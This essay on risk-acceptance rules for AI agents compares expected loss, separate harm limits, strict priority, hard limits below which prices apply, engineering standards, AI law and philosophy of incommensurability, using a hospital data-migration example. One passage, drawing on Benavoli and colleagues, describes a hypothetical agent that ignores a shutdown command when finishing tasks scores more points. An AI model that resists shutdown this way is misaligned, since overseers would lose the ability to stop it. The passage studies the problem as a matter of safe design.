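ELECTRE, a family of decision methods that the French researcher Bernard Roy began developing in the 1960s, uses a veto that compares two options with each other instead of with a fixed limit. One option outranks another if the criteria on which it does at least as well carry enough weight, and if it isn't worse on any criterion by more than a "veto threshold". The weights work like votes and don't convert records into dollars. Suppose money has a weight of 0.6 and records 0.4, an option needs 0.6 to win, and the veto threshold is 60 records. X outranks W because it loses less money and exposes only 50 more records. Y outranks X because it loses less money still and exposes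 only 20 more records than X. But Y exposes 70 more records than W, so it can't outrank W however much money it saves. W can't outrank Y either, because it does better only on records, which have a weight of 0.4, so the method leaves the two unranked.

Under strict priority, or lexicographic ordering, an agent compares actions on the most important harm and considers the next only to break a tie. If records come first, the agent picks Z, which loses $991,000 more than W to spare one record. Separate limits would rule out Z because it exceeds the limit on money. In the hospital example, an agent that gives patients' lives strict priority picks Plan C, the only plan with no risk of death, and would still pick it if the plan exposed ten times as many records.

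### Why a reserve can't cover every harm

Banks hold capital, money set aside to absorb losses, and a dollar of it offsets a dollar lost anywhere in the bank. Nagaraj and Lee argue that nothing can do the same for harms caused by AI agents. Their three-part argument is the fullest recent case for keeping different kinds of harm separate.

Nagaraj and Lee reject any exchange rate between harms because the harms have no common unit. In a single session, an agent can leak passwords, misdirect a payment and break a compliance rule, and they write that an analyst who fixes a rate between these "hides a value judgement inside a constant".

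Protections against different harms aren't interchangeable. An operator can't use spare review capacity to restore a deleted backup. Adding more of the same protection also helps less and less. In one simulation, the loss that only one session in a hundred exceeds falls by $4,056 per unit of human review at first, but by only $589 per unit once review is nearly saturated.

Finally, a reserve can replace lost money, but it can't get stolen records back from a thief or revive a patient who has died. On this view, Chen's proposal to charge each action against a reserve would work for refunds and downtime but not for the most important harms.

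The third argument, that some harms are irreversible, is hard to dispute, but it doesn't rule out putting a price on them. Death is completely irreversible, and the value of a statistical life (VSL) already puts a price on it. Money can't repair an irreversible harm afterwards, but it may still help us weigh the risk in advance.

The first argument is closer to an assertion than a proof. It is convincing for records, because fines, damages and insurance produce a wide range of prices for them. It is weaker for deaths, because official prices vary far less and the difference rarely changes the decision.

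Setting a limit also involves a value judgement, since somebody has to decide that 100 exposed records are tolerable and 101 are not. Nagaraj and Lee do not deny this, but they want someone to be responsible for each judgement. The finance department would set the limit on money, the security or privacy office the limit on data, and the compliance department the limit on breaches of rules. Only a risk committee or the board could trade one against another. That is better than an engineer setting an exchange rate in a configuration file, although a board could also approve an exchange rate.

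### The acceptance rule

Nagaraj and Lee turn the argument into a test that an agent must pass before deployment. For each kind of harm, they limit the expected shortfall, which is the average loss across the worst cases. At the 99% level, the worst cases are the worst 1% of sessions. They then add a ceiling on the chance of an irreversible catastrophe:

expected shortfall of harm k ≤ limit k, for every harm k, and

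P(irreversible catastrophe) ≤ ε.

Suppose an agent runs 1,000 sessions. In the ten worst, nine lose $1,000 each and one loses $80,000. The expected shortfall at the 99% level is the average of those ten losses, $89,000 ÷ 10 = $8,900, so the agent fails if the limit is $2,500. It would pass if the limit applied to the 99th-percentile loss, which only one session in a hundred exceeds, because that loss is at most $1,000. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation without any protections, the expected shortfall is about $166,000, roughly ten times the 99th-percentile loss.

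Expected shortfall also solves the earlier problem of two agents that each met a rule on rare losses but broke it together. Each agent had a 0.8% chance of losing $1 million, so its expected shortfall at the 99% level is $800,000, and the pair's is about $1.01 million. A group's expected shortfall never exceeds the sum of its members' shortfalls, so an operator can divide a limit among agents and approve them one at a time.

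Nagaraj and Lee's first simulation has a $2,500 limit on money and limits of 6 points each on an index of data exposure and an index of compliance breaches, with ε at 1 in 1,000 per session. These values, like their other parameters, are illustrative. Separate limits don't remove every exchange rate, because an index still needs rates within one kind of harm. Whoever builds a data index has to decide how many leaked email addresses count as much as one leaked psychiatric diagnosis.

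The limit on catastrophes is less strict than it looks, because at a million sessions a year, a limit of 1 in 1,000 permits 1,000 irreversible catastrophes. In simulation, human review alone could not reduce the number below about 660 a year. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the operator should make catastrophic actions impossible, for example by withholding permission to send irrevocable payments, instead of setting a tolerable rate for them.

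They support this with a calculation that needs no simulation. Suppose each irreversible transfer costs at least $50,000 and, under the worst attack considered, about 0.59% of sessions contain one. Those sessions make up 59% of the worst 1%, so the expected shortfall is at least 0.59 × $50,000, or about $30,000. If review and rollback can't stop the transfers, no amount of either will bring the shortfall below $2,500. But if reviewers intercepted 95% of the transfers, the minimum would drop to about $1,500, and the calculation would no longer show that the agent must fail.

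In a second example with stronger protections, the ceiling on catastrophe is redundant. The operator has to block about 90% of irreversible transfers to meet the ceiling, but about 99% to meet the $2,500 limit on money. Nagaraj and Lee note that other parameters could reverse this. The ceiling is also redundant only because their catastrophe is financial. If the irreversible event were a patient's death, the limit on money might not cover it at all, and the operator would need a separate limit on deaths.

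### The hospital under separate limits

The hospital's three plans compare differently under the acceptance rule than under expected loss. The table shows the expected shortfall at the 99% level.

| Plan | Money | Records | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: move at once | $200,000 | 50,000 | 0.001 |
| B: pause the clinical system | $300,000 | 0 | 0.01 |
| C: use an outside vendor | $20,000 | 50,000 | 0 |

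A leak is twice as likely under Plan C as under Plan A, but the two plans look equally bad for records because the worst 1% of outcomes under each are all full leaks. Suppose the finance department sets its limit at $500,000, the privacy office at 10,000 records, and the patient safety office at 0.02 deaths. Only Plan B meets all three limits, and it is the plan most likely to kill someone, even though each limit may look reasonable to the office that set it. If the patient safety office tightens its limit to 0.005 deaths, no plan passes.

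A defender of separate limits can reply that the operator should then look for a better plan. If the agent moved the records in ten batches of 5,000 and could reach only one batch at a time, and if each batch independently had a 1% chance of leaking, the expected shortfall would fall from 50,000 records to about 7,200. The hospital would still expect to expose 500 records on average, so a calculation of expected loss would show no benefit. Limits can thus lead an operator to choose a plan in which a single failure does less damage. But when no better plan exists, somebody has to decide which limit to relax, and the limits provide no basis for that choice.

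### When no finite price is high enough

Nagaraj and Lee argue that setting a very high price on the gravest harms, which a supporter of the money scale might suggest in place of a limit, would not rule those harms out. However large the penalty, they object, an agent could still cause the harm and pay if the gain were large enough.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) makes a similar argument about how to design an agent that shuts down when told to. Suppose the agent scores 100 points for obeying a shutdown command and up to 50 for each task it completes. With one task left it obeys, but with three left it can score 150 by ignoring the command. A bigger bonus for obeying doesn't fix this, because enough remaining tasks would still outweigh it. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity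 plus 10 equals infinity plus 50, so the agent could no longer tell a good way of doing a task from a bad one.

One proposed solution is strict priority. The agent compares its options first on obedience and then, among equally obedient ones, on how well they accomplish the tasks. Such preferences are called non-Archimedean because no number of smaller goods adds up to the greater one. Dollar prices do add up, so if the risk of a death in Plan A is priced at $142, an agent comes out $1 ahead by running that risk once to save $1 on each of 143 tasks.

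Benavoli and colleagues also doubt that anyone could learn the right exchange rate by watching people choose. In their model, a person forced to choose between options she can't compare applies a different weight each time, so her choices look inconsistent to the agent even though she is rational. They assume people choose this way and don't test the assumption.

Strict priority is unusually easy to apply to a shutdown command, because an agent either obeys or doesn't. Benavoli and colleagues would also put "do not kill" at the top of the hierarchy. They concede that, read literally, this rule could stop a robot from driving to fetch coffee, since driving always carries some chance of a fatal accident. They think such rules can work if the surrounding systems can bring the agent to a safe state, but leave the implementation to future work. A limit avoids this problem by allowing a small risk,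 but someone has to decide how much risk to allow.

### Separate ratings in engineering standards

Engineers have rated different kinds of harm side by side for decades. The US Department of Defense's safety standard for military systems, *MIL-STD-882E*, sorts possible accidents into four severity categories. An accident belongs in a category if it meets any of that category's criteria.

| Category | People | Money |
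|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury costing one or more working days | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury costing no working days | Under $100,000 |

Environmental damage has its own criteria, but personal data has none. The worst criterion decides the category, and nothing adds up across them. An accident that permanently disables part of someone's body and also destroys $9 million of equipment is critical, just as it would be with either consequence alone. (The separation isn't complete, because the standard's definition of monetary loss includes the cost of injuries and any fines.)

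Engineers then combine the category with a probability level to get a risk of high, serious, medium or low. The probability levels are broad. For example, the standard's predecessor defined "remote" as a chance between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000 over the life of an item. The risk of a death is remote under both Plan A and Plan B, so both would be rated serious, although Plan B is ten times as dangerous. The standard rates whole systems, and a safeguard that rates thousands of single actions would need finer levels.

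Vehicle security deals with a mix of harms closer to those an AI agent can cause. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) describes the international standard ISO/SAE 21434, under which analysts rate each damage scenario's effects on road users in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. They rate each category as severe, major, moderate or negligible, and can add other categories if they justify them. A leak of drivers' location histories might be severe for privacy and negligible for safety.

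In practice, the software company itemis explains, each firm decides for itself what counts as major or severe, and the separate ratings end up as a single impact level, which analysts combine with how feasible an attack is. If the firm takes the worst rating, a severe privacy harm stays severe whatever the other ratings are. If it adds up scores, it again sets exchange rates between kinds of harm. Ansys' *Risk Graph* gives the safety scores in HEAVENS, another method for vehicle security: 0 for no injury, 10 for light and moderate injuries, 100 for severe injuries that the victim will probably survive, and 1,000 for injuries that are fatal or that the victim may not survive. A firm that adds these to its scores for other categories decides, perhaps without noticing, how much money or privacy equals a death.

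### Deaths or dollars in AI law

Two American laws on advanced AI set separate thresholds for casualties and property loss. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as help with a biological weapon. New York's RAISE Act had a threshold of 100 people or $1 billion when the legislature passed it in 2025, but the version amended in 2026 uses California's figures. Neither law has a threshold for exposed records.

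Critics of separate limits can object that the limits imply an exchange rate anyway. If 50 casualties and $1 billion trigger the same duties, the legislature seems to have priced a casualty at $20 million. The same calculation works for the military standards, including the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882D System Safety* (2000), which MIL-STD-882E replaced.

| Threshold | People | Money | Dollars per person |
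|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882D, catastrophic | 1 death | $1 million | $1 million |
| MIL-STD-882E, catastrophic | 1 death | $10 million | $10 million |
| MIL-STD-882D, critical | 3 in hospital | $200,000 | $67,000 |
| MIL-STD-882E, critical | 3 in hospital | $1 million | $333,000 |
| RAISE Act as first passed | 100 dead or seriously injured | $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | 50 dead or seriously injured | $1 billion | $20 million |

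These figures vary in ways that would be odd for prices, though the objection is tempting because some of them are close to the $14.2 million that the US Department of Transportation uses for a death. Between the two military standards, the apparent price of a death rose tenfold while the criterion for harm to people stayed the same. Under the older standard, users were supposed to set the dollar amounts according to the size of each system, so a death would have been worth more on a large ship than on a small radio. In New York, the apparent price doubled because the legislature lowered the threshold for the number of people harmed. Both AI laws also count a serious injury the same as a death, whereas the Department of Transportation values a serious injury at about a tenth of a death.

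Unlike these thresholds, an exchange rate would also let different kinds of harm add up. An incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither part of California's test. At $20 million per person, the total would be $1.7 billion, well above the test's monetary threshold. The thresholds also don't distinguish between harms above the line, so 51 deaths and 5,000 deaths both count simply as catastrophic. Both parts of the test call for the same response. A legislature can want developers to plan for both kinds of disaster without believing that the two are equally bad, just as a hospital can require a senior doctor's signature for both a risky operation and an expensive one.

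The objection is right that anyone who sets two thresholds has made some comparison, if only of how much attention each harm deserves. An exchange rate between the harms can also emerge when an operator looks for the cheapest way to meet its limits. In Nagaraj and Lee's second example, relaxing the data limit by one point would save 0.48 units of cost and relaxing the compliance limit by the same amount would save 0.30, so at the margin a point of data exposure trades for 1.6 points of compliance breaches. That ratio measures the relative cost of preventing each harm. If better rollback tools halved the cost of protecting data, the ratio would also halve, although a leak would hurt the people in the records as much as before.

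## Hard limits first, prices below them

Several plans can meet all the separate limits, which then give no way to choose between them. A money scale always produces a choice, but it has no point at which a danger becomes too great to accept. The combined approach uses a hard limit to remove the most dangerous options, then uses prices to choose among the rest. British safety regulators have worked this way since the late 1980s.

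### Three regions of risk

An inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, led by Sir Frank Layfield, recommended in 1987 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power is tolerable. HSE issued the first version in February 1988. In 2001, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the approach to every industry.

HSE built the framework from three simpler rules because it found each one inadequate alone. The first gives everyone a right to a minimum level of protection, but it can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases. The second compares costs and benefits in money, but it sets no upper limit on the risk a person may have to bear. The third requires the best available technology, which would force furniture makers, for example, to keep their workshops as clean as a medicine factory.

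In the combined framework, a person's yearly risk of death falls into one of three regions.

| Region | Yearly risk of death | What the regulator expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits |
| Tolerable | Between that limit and 1 in 1,000,000 | Reduce the risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate |
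| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Usually nothing more, though the legal duty to take reasonable precautions remains |

Good practice applies in all three regions, usually without any calculation. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, the guard must be there even if the machine runs only briefly. An operator could treat an AI agent the same way, for example by requiring a tested backup before any bulk deletion. This protection then wouldn't depend on an estimate of how likely the agent is to make a mistake.

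HSE also regards an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 years. Suppose an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 50 of its 10,000 neighbours once in 2,000 years on average. Each neighbour's risk of death is only 1 in 400,000 a year, well inside the tolerable region, but the plant fails the criterion for large accidents.

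### Gross disproportion

Risks in the middle region must be made "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The test for this comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, the Court of Appeal required the owner to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner could leave out a precaution only if this sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

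HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* turns this into arithmetic. A company need not adopt a measure if

cost of the measure ÷ value of the harm it prevents > disproportion factor.

The factor is above 1 and rises with the risk. According to the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), the factor used in nuclear practice is 10 at the upper end of the tolerable region and 1 at the lower end.

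Suppose a safety valve lowers a worker's yearly chance of death by 1 in 10,000 for 20 years. It prevents 0.002 deaths on average, worth £4,528 at HSE's price of £2,264,000 per death. At a factor of 1, a company may refuse to fit the valve if it costs more than £4,528. At a factor of 10, the company must pay up to £45,280, or £22.6 million per death prevented. Below the limit, the British scheme's effective price per death therefore rises as the risk gets closer to unacceptable.

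That price doesn't depend on the size of the company. When the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) applies the test, it ignores whether the company can afford the measure. A GDPR fine, by contrast, can rise with the company's turnover even when the harm stays the same.

### The limits in practice

The upper limits rarely affect decisions. In 1999/2000, the yearly death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) and 1 in 21,000 in construction, both far below the limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers. HSE explains that it derived the limits for the activities that are hardest to control, and that most industries do much better. Most decisions therefore depend on good practice and the disproportion test.

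HSE does not treat the figures as final either. The public's yearly risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million in the late 1990s, low enough to be broadly acceptable. HSE still enforced the rules firmly, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and endangering their tenants. It will also consider exceptional reasons for keeping an activity whose risk is above the upper limit. An automatic safeguard can't make these judgements, so an operator who copies the figures also needs to decide who may make exceptions.

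The lower boundary has caused more trouble, at least in the nuclear industry. ONR combined the figure of 1 in 1,000,000 with an assumption that each sievert of radiation adds 5% to a person's risk of death. That gives a yearly dose of

0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts.

The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures. ONR intended the lower figure as the point where its inspectors should stop asking for improvements, but the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* found that companies and regulators had come to treat it as a target. One reactor design gained expensive air filters that cut emissions by only one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

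The review recommended that Parliament replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate. It noted that other countries don't use the stricter test, and that the Supreme Court judge Lord Mance had called it "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording". In March 2026 the UK government decided to keep the three regions, ask an expert panel how the nuclear industry should apply them, and define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation. So the limit stayed, and the dispute was over how much to spend on safety below it.

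### Adequate protection and the price of a dose

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also separates a hard requirement from a priced one. Every reactor must give the public adequate protection, and the NRC sets that level of protection without regard to cost. It compares costs with benefits for improvements beyond that level.

It measures part of the benefit in person-rems. A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and one person-rem is a dose of one rem to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people. The NRC used to value each person-rem avoided at $2,000, and later raised this to $5,200 in 2014 dollars. A Federal Register (2022) notice gives the two numbers behind the new price, a value of a statistical life of $9.0 million and a cancer death risk of 0.00058 per person-rem:

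$9,000,000 × 0.00058 = $5,220, or about $5,200.

Suppose a $12 million modification would avoid 2,000 person-rems over a reactor's life. Ignoring discounting and any other benefits, the health benefit is worth $10.4 million, so the modification isn't justified. If the NRC used the $14.2 million price of a death instead, each person-rem would be worth about $8,200 and the benefit would be $16.5 million, enough to justify the modification. But the reactor would have to meet the standard of adequate protection at either price, so an error in the price can only affect how much safety it gets beyond that standard.

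### Hard limits for AI agents

*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) proposes the same order for AI agents. The system first removes any action that breaks a security rule. It then ranks the remaining actions by risk, using the likelihood of each threat and its effects in areas such as privacy, compliance and the business. A poor risk estimate can therefore lead the system to choose the wrong permitted action, but not a forbidden one.

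Unlike a rule such as "never send patient data outside the hospital", a limit on the chance of a death has to specify a probability. AI developers offer little precedent for this. Developers of the most advanced models mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, without stating how likely or severe a harm is allowed to be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts them with the aviation industry, which limits the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour.

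An operator could use HSE's figures, but they apply to one person's risk over a year, whereas the hospital's estimates give the chance that one action kills anybody. If 500 patients share the risk of Plan B equally, each faces a 1 in 5 million chance of death, which is broadly acceptable as long as the hospital does nothing else as dangerous to them that year. If the whole risk falls on one patient, that patient's chance of death is 1 in 10,000, which is HSE's limit for the public. This is another reason for the safeguard to track each person's risk.

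### The hospital's plans under every rule

The comparison below prices each exposed record at $160 and each death at $14.2 million. Its hard limits apply to the total chance that the action causes a death, so they are stricter than HSE's limits on individual risk. For separate limits on money, records and deaths, it uses Nagaraj and Lee's acceptance rule with the limits assumed earlier: $500,000, 10,000 records and 0.02 deaths across the worst 1% of outcomes.

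| Rule | A: move at once | B: pause the clinical system | C: use an outside vendor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $100,142 | $301,420 | $180,000 | A |
| Expected loss, with deaths at ten times the price | $101,420 | $314,200 | $180,000 | A |
| Worst-case loss | $22.4 million | $14.5 million | $8.02 million | C |
| Strict priority for life | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | No risk | C |
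| Separate limits | Fails on records | Passes | Fails on records | B |
| Death limit of 1 in 1,000,000, then expected loss | Fails | Fails | $180,000 | C |
| Death limit of 1 in 20,000, then expected loss | $100,142 | Fails | $180,000 | A |

Each plan ranks first under at least one rule. Plan A has the lowest expected loss, mainly because it is less likely than Plan C to leak the records and costs far less than Plan B.

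Nobody can die under Plan C, so it has the lowest worst-case loss and is also the choice under strict priority for life. Plan A has the highest worst-case loss, made up of $14.2 million for a death, $8 million for the records and the full $200,000 for downtime.

The separate limits again leave only Plan B, the most dangerous to patients, because both alternatives exceed the limit on records.

When a hard limit on the chance of death applies before prices, the choice depends on where the limit is set. At 1 in 1,000,000, only Plan C meets the limit, so prices don't affect the choice. At 1 in 20,000, Plans A and C both meet it, and Plan A is chosen because its expected loss is lower. This limit excludes only Plan B, which was already the most expensive.

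The row with deaths at ten times the usual price approximates the British disproportion test near the upper limit. Moving from Plan A to Plan C would remove a risk worth $142, or $1,420 after multiplying by ten, but would add $80,000 of expected data harm. The sacrifice is grossly disproportionate if it includes the data harm. However, the British test was written for the money, time and trouble of safety measures, and leaked records may not fit any of these. If the hospital leaves the leaked records out, both plans have an expected cost of $20,000, so Plan C removes the risk of death at no extra cost and the test requires it. A combined scheme therefore needs a rule for which other harms count against a safety measure.

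### How far the results depend on the inputs

Plan A has the lowest expected loss, and some inputs could change a lot without altering that. The table shows how far each input would have to move, with the others held fixed, before another plan had a lower expected loss.

| Input | Value used | Change needed | New choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per record | $160 | Above about $563 | B |
| Price per death | $14.2 million | Above about $8 billion | C |
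| Chance of a leak under Plan A | 1% | Above about 2% | C |
| Chance of a death under Plan A | 1 in 100,000 | Above about 1 in 178 | C |

The $8 billion figure is Plan C's $80,000 of extra expected data harm divided by the 0.00001 deaths the plan avoids. No official price of a death is anywhere near that high. Doubling the chance of a leak has about the same effect as multiplying the price of a death by 560, so a hospital choosing between these plans on expected loss should put its effort into estimating leaks.

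The last row gives the best reason to add a hard limit. Even if Plan A had a 1 in 200 chance of killing a patient, its expected loss would still be lower than Plan C's. Choosing by expected loss alone would mean accepting that risk of death to avoid exposing 500 more records on average. Either hard limit in the comparison would rule out Plan A at that level of risk.

Choosing by worst-case loss is much more sensitive to prices. Plan B has the lowest worst-case loss if a death costs less than $7.72 million, so switching from the American price to the British one changes the choice from the plan with no risk of death to Plan B, which has the highest risk. Plan B also has the lowest worst-case loss if an exposed record costs more than about $290.

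At $160 per record, a death limit of 1 in 20,000 leads to the same choice as expected loss. At $1,000 per record, the expected losses are $520,142 for Plan A, $301,420 for Plan B and $1.02 million for Plan C. Plan B now has the lowest expected loss, but the limit still excludes it, which leaves Plan A as the option with the lower expected loss. If the $1,000 came from a fine schedule that overstates the harm, the limit has prevented an inflated price from exposing patients to more risk. If the $1,000 was accurate, the hospital has accepted almost $219,000 more expected harm to avoid 0.00009 expected deaths, or about $2.4 billion per death avoided.

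### Objections to hard limits

Critics can say that a hard limit only moves the trade-off to the stage when the limit is set. HSE accepts that its boundaries are negotiated and reflect both people's values and what industry can practicably achieve. If every mine and building site could cheaply reduce its risk to 1 in 10,000, a limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers would be hard to defend.

A defender can accept this and still want the limit. People who set it in advance don't know which project it will stop, whereas a manager who prices a risk during a project may have a deadline to meet. A limit on individual risk also protects each person. Without it, a company could save enough money across a million customers to outweigh a grave danger to one employee.

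This reply justifies having a limit, but the operator still has to decide where to set it. If each record is priced at $160, a limit of 1 in 1,000,000 makes the hospital give up Plan A at a cost of $8 billion per death avoided. At 50 cents per record, the cost is $25 million, less than twice the American price of a death. An operator should therefore work out what a proposed limit would cost in typical cases before adopting it, even if no agent will be allowed to exceed it in exchange for other benefits.

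The other common objection is that tiny differences in risk can have large effects at the boundary. Suppose the limit on the risk of a death is 1 in 100,000, and a new estimate raises Plan A's risk from exactly 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 99,000. The extra risk is worth about $1.43, but it forces the hospital to adopt Plan C, which adds almost $80,000 to the expected loss.

Any rule that separates permitted actions from forbidden ones has this feature, including a cap on the money scale. The British disproportion factor can reduce the jump, because companies already have to spend more on safety as they approach the limit. It has little effect in the hospital case, where even a factor of 10 raises the price of Plan A's risk to only $1,420.

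The jump matters more when nobody knows the risk accurately. An engineer might estimate Plan A's chance of causing a death at 1 in 100,000 but consider anything from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 plausible. A limit of 1 in 20,000 falls inside that range. The operator could require plans to pass on the pessimistic estimate, which would block Plan A, or send such cases to a person. That person could find out whether any patient's treatment depends on the database during the move, which might narrow the range enough to show whether the plan passes.

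## Whether these harms can be compared at all

Even after a hard limit rules out some plans, the hospital needs an exchange rate between its patients' privacy and its own money to choose among the rest. Nagaraj and Lee deny that a defensible rate exists. Philosophers call such harms incommensurable, but they use the word for more than one claim, and people who reject putting prices on these harms often confuse the claims.

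One claim is that two harms have no common unit, so we can say which is worse but not by how much. A stronger claim is that we can't even rank them, because neither is worse and they aren't equally bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses "incommensurable" in this stronger sense. A separate moral objection is that some things should not have a price, even if we could work one out.

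The lack of a common unit is only a small problem for a money scale. Suppose a hospital must either expose one patient's file to a stranger or lose some money. Its managers would accept a $1 loss to protect the file, but not a $10 million loss. If they can always say which harm is worse, their answer changes at some sum in between. If it changes at $500, that is their price for the file. If they can also rank every gamble involving the two harms consistently, they can use such prices to calculate expected losses.

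This method fails if no financial loss, however large, is as bad as exposing the file. The philosopher James Griffin calls this trumping. But trumping still ranks the harms, as strict priority does, so it doesn't show that they can't be compared.

### One patient file against a sum of money

The main argument that some things can't be ranked is the small-improvement argument. Joseph Raz made it about a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, but it applies equally well to the patient's file:

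1. The managers consider losing $500 and exposing the file, and judge that neither is worse.
2. Losing $490 is better than losing $500.
3. The managers still don't think that losing $490 is better than exposing the file.

If losing $500 and exposing the file were equally bad, losing $490 would be better than exposing the file. The managers deny this, so if all three judgements are correct, exposing the file is neither better than losing $500, nor worse, nor equally bad.

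A single price can't represent these judgements. If exposing a file is priced at exactly $500, losing $490 is always better than exposing one. But the managers may still be sure about more extreme sums. Suppose they would clearly rather lose any sum below $100 than expose a file, but would rather expose a file than lose more than $1,000. They can then compare the hospital's plans using prices from $100 to $1,000 per file.

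Plan A has a lower expected loss than Plan C throughout the range, so the hospital can discard Plan C. Plan A has a lower expected loss than Plan B at $100 but a higher one at $1,000, so the hospital can't rank those two. If the range ended at $500 instead, Plan A would have the lowest expected loss at every price in it. A hospital that can't rank one file against $500 therefore can't set a single exact price, but it can still use a range of prices, and sometimes the range is enough to decide.

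### Vagueness and parity

The managers may hesitate only because they don't know enough. If they learned who would read the file and what that person would do with it, they might be able to rank the two harms.

The philosopher John Broome thinks such harms are hard to compare because "worse than" is vague. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, and "worse than" can have borderline cases too. On this view, it is neither true nor false that losing $500 is worse than exposing the file.

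Broome's argument depends on what he calls the collapsing principle. Applied here, the principle is that if exposing the file is definitely not worse than a loss, and it isn't false that the loss is worse, then the loss is worse. Suppose the managers truly could not rank a range of losses against exposing the file, and that range had a blurred upper edge near $1,000. At that edge, exposing the file is definitely not worse than the loss, but it is unclear whether the loss is worse. Because this is unclear rather than false, the principle implies that the loss is worse, which contradicts its being unclear. Broome concludes that no such range can have a blurred edge, and that none exists, because any real range would have one.

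Other philosophers have published counterexamples to the collapsing principle, which weaken this argument. Vagueness might still explain why the managers hesitate, and an operator could deal with it more easily than with harms that truly can't be ranked. The law sets an exact age of adulthood even though growing up has no exact end. An operator could choose $500 from the vague range in the same way, and the choice would be partly arbitrary but not mistaken.

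In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) proposes a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls being "on a par". She thinks we can compare Mozart's creativity with Michelangelo's, even though she thinks neither was more creative than the other and they weren't exactly equal.

Chang's argument for this can be adapted to the file. A loss of $1 is comparable with exposing the file, because it is less bad. The loss can then be raised one dollar at a time. Chang holds that such a small change, in one respect only, can't make two comparable things incomparable. A loss of $500 must therefore also be comparable with exposing the file. If it is neither better, nor worse, nor equally bad, the two must be on a par.

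Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with". The argument resembles the old puzzle in which taking one grain from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, but taking enough grains does.

The dispute affects when a choice counts as justified. Chang thinks justification requires some positive relation between the options, and that being on a par is enough. The economist Amartya Sen requires only that the chosen option not be worse than any other. Hsieh (2007), in *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?*, argues that even a choice between incomparable options can be justified on grounds that Chang's side could accept. On all three views, the hospital could reasonably choose either Plan A or Plan B if the two were on a par.

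Some risky plans can also be compared even when the harms involved are unranked. Suppose, in an example from the philosopher Caspar Hare, that a coin toss decides what happens. Under one plan, heads exposes the file and tails loses $500. Under the other, heads loses $490, and tails exposes the file but saves $10. However the coin lands, neither plan has the better outcome. But both plans have the same chance of each harm, and each outcome of the second is $10 better than the matching outcome of the first, so Hare would choose the second. A safeguard could follow this rule without putting a price on the file.

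### Choosing without measuring

Supporters of the money scale argue that every choice implies a price, but a choice doesn't reveal a price if neither option was worse. Suppose the hospital pays $500 to protect one file in March, then refuses to pay $490 to protect a similar one in April. If these choices measure a file's value, it is worth at least $500 and at most $490, which is impossible. But if neither option was worse on either occasion, both choices were reasonable. Similarly, someone who becomes a lawyer instead of a clarinettist hasn't shown that law is the better career.

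This answers the inference from choices to values, but it leaves two practical problems. The April patient can fairly ask why the hospital spent more on somebody else. And a series of choices that each seem reasonable can leave the hospital worse off. Suppose an agent plans to accept a loss of $500, switches to exposing the file, then switches again to accepting a loss of $600. If exposing the file can't be ranked against either loss, each switch is allowed, but the hospital ends up losing $100 more than it would have under the original plan.

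Broome's remedy is to treat rejecting an option as also rejecting any worse version of it. An agent that had chosen to expose the file rather than lose $500 would then refuse to switch to losing $600, unless it had reason to disown its first choice. To follow this rule, the agent has to keep a record of its choices. A fixed price prevents the cycle without such a record and treats both patients alike. This gives a hospital good reason to adopt a price as a policy, even if no fact about value makes that price the right one.

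### Whether pricing is wrong in itself

Even an exact price could be the wrong thing to use. Raz imagines someone offering a person a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant, and Raz thinks this reaction is part of companionship, so anyone willing to put a price on companionship is incapable of having it. He doesn't claim that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who chose the money would be acting against reason. Chang objects in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability* that this view makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

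Medical confidentiality may be a similar relationship. A hospital willing to sell a psychiatric file to a newspaper for enough money isn't keeping the patient's confidence, even if no newspaper ever offers enough. But none of the hospital's three plans involves a sale. Any way of storing records carries some risk of a leak, and a hospital doesn't betray its patients by limiting what it spends on security. Raz's argument is therefore a good reason to forbid an agent to trade records for gain, but a much weaker reason to forbid it to weigh one accidental risk against another.

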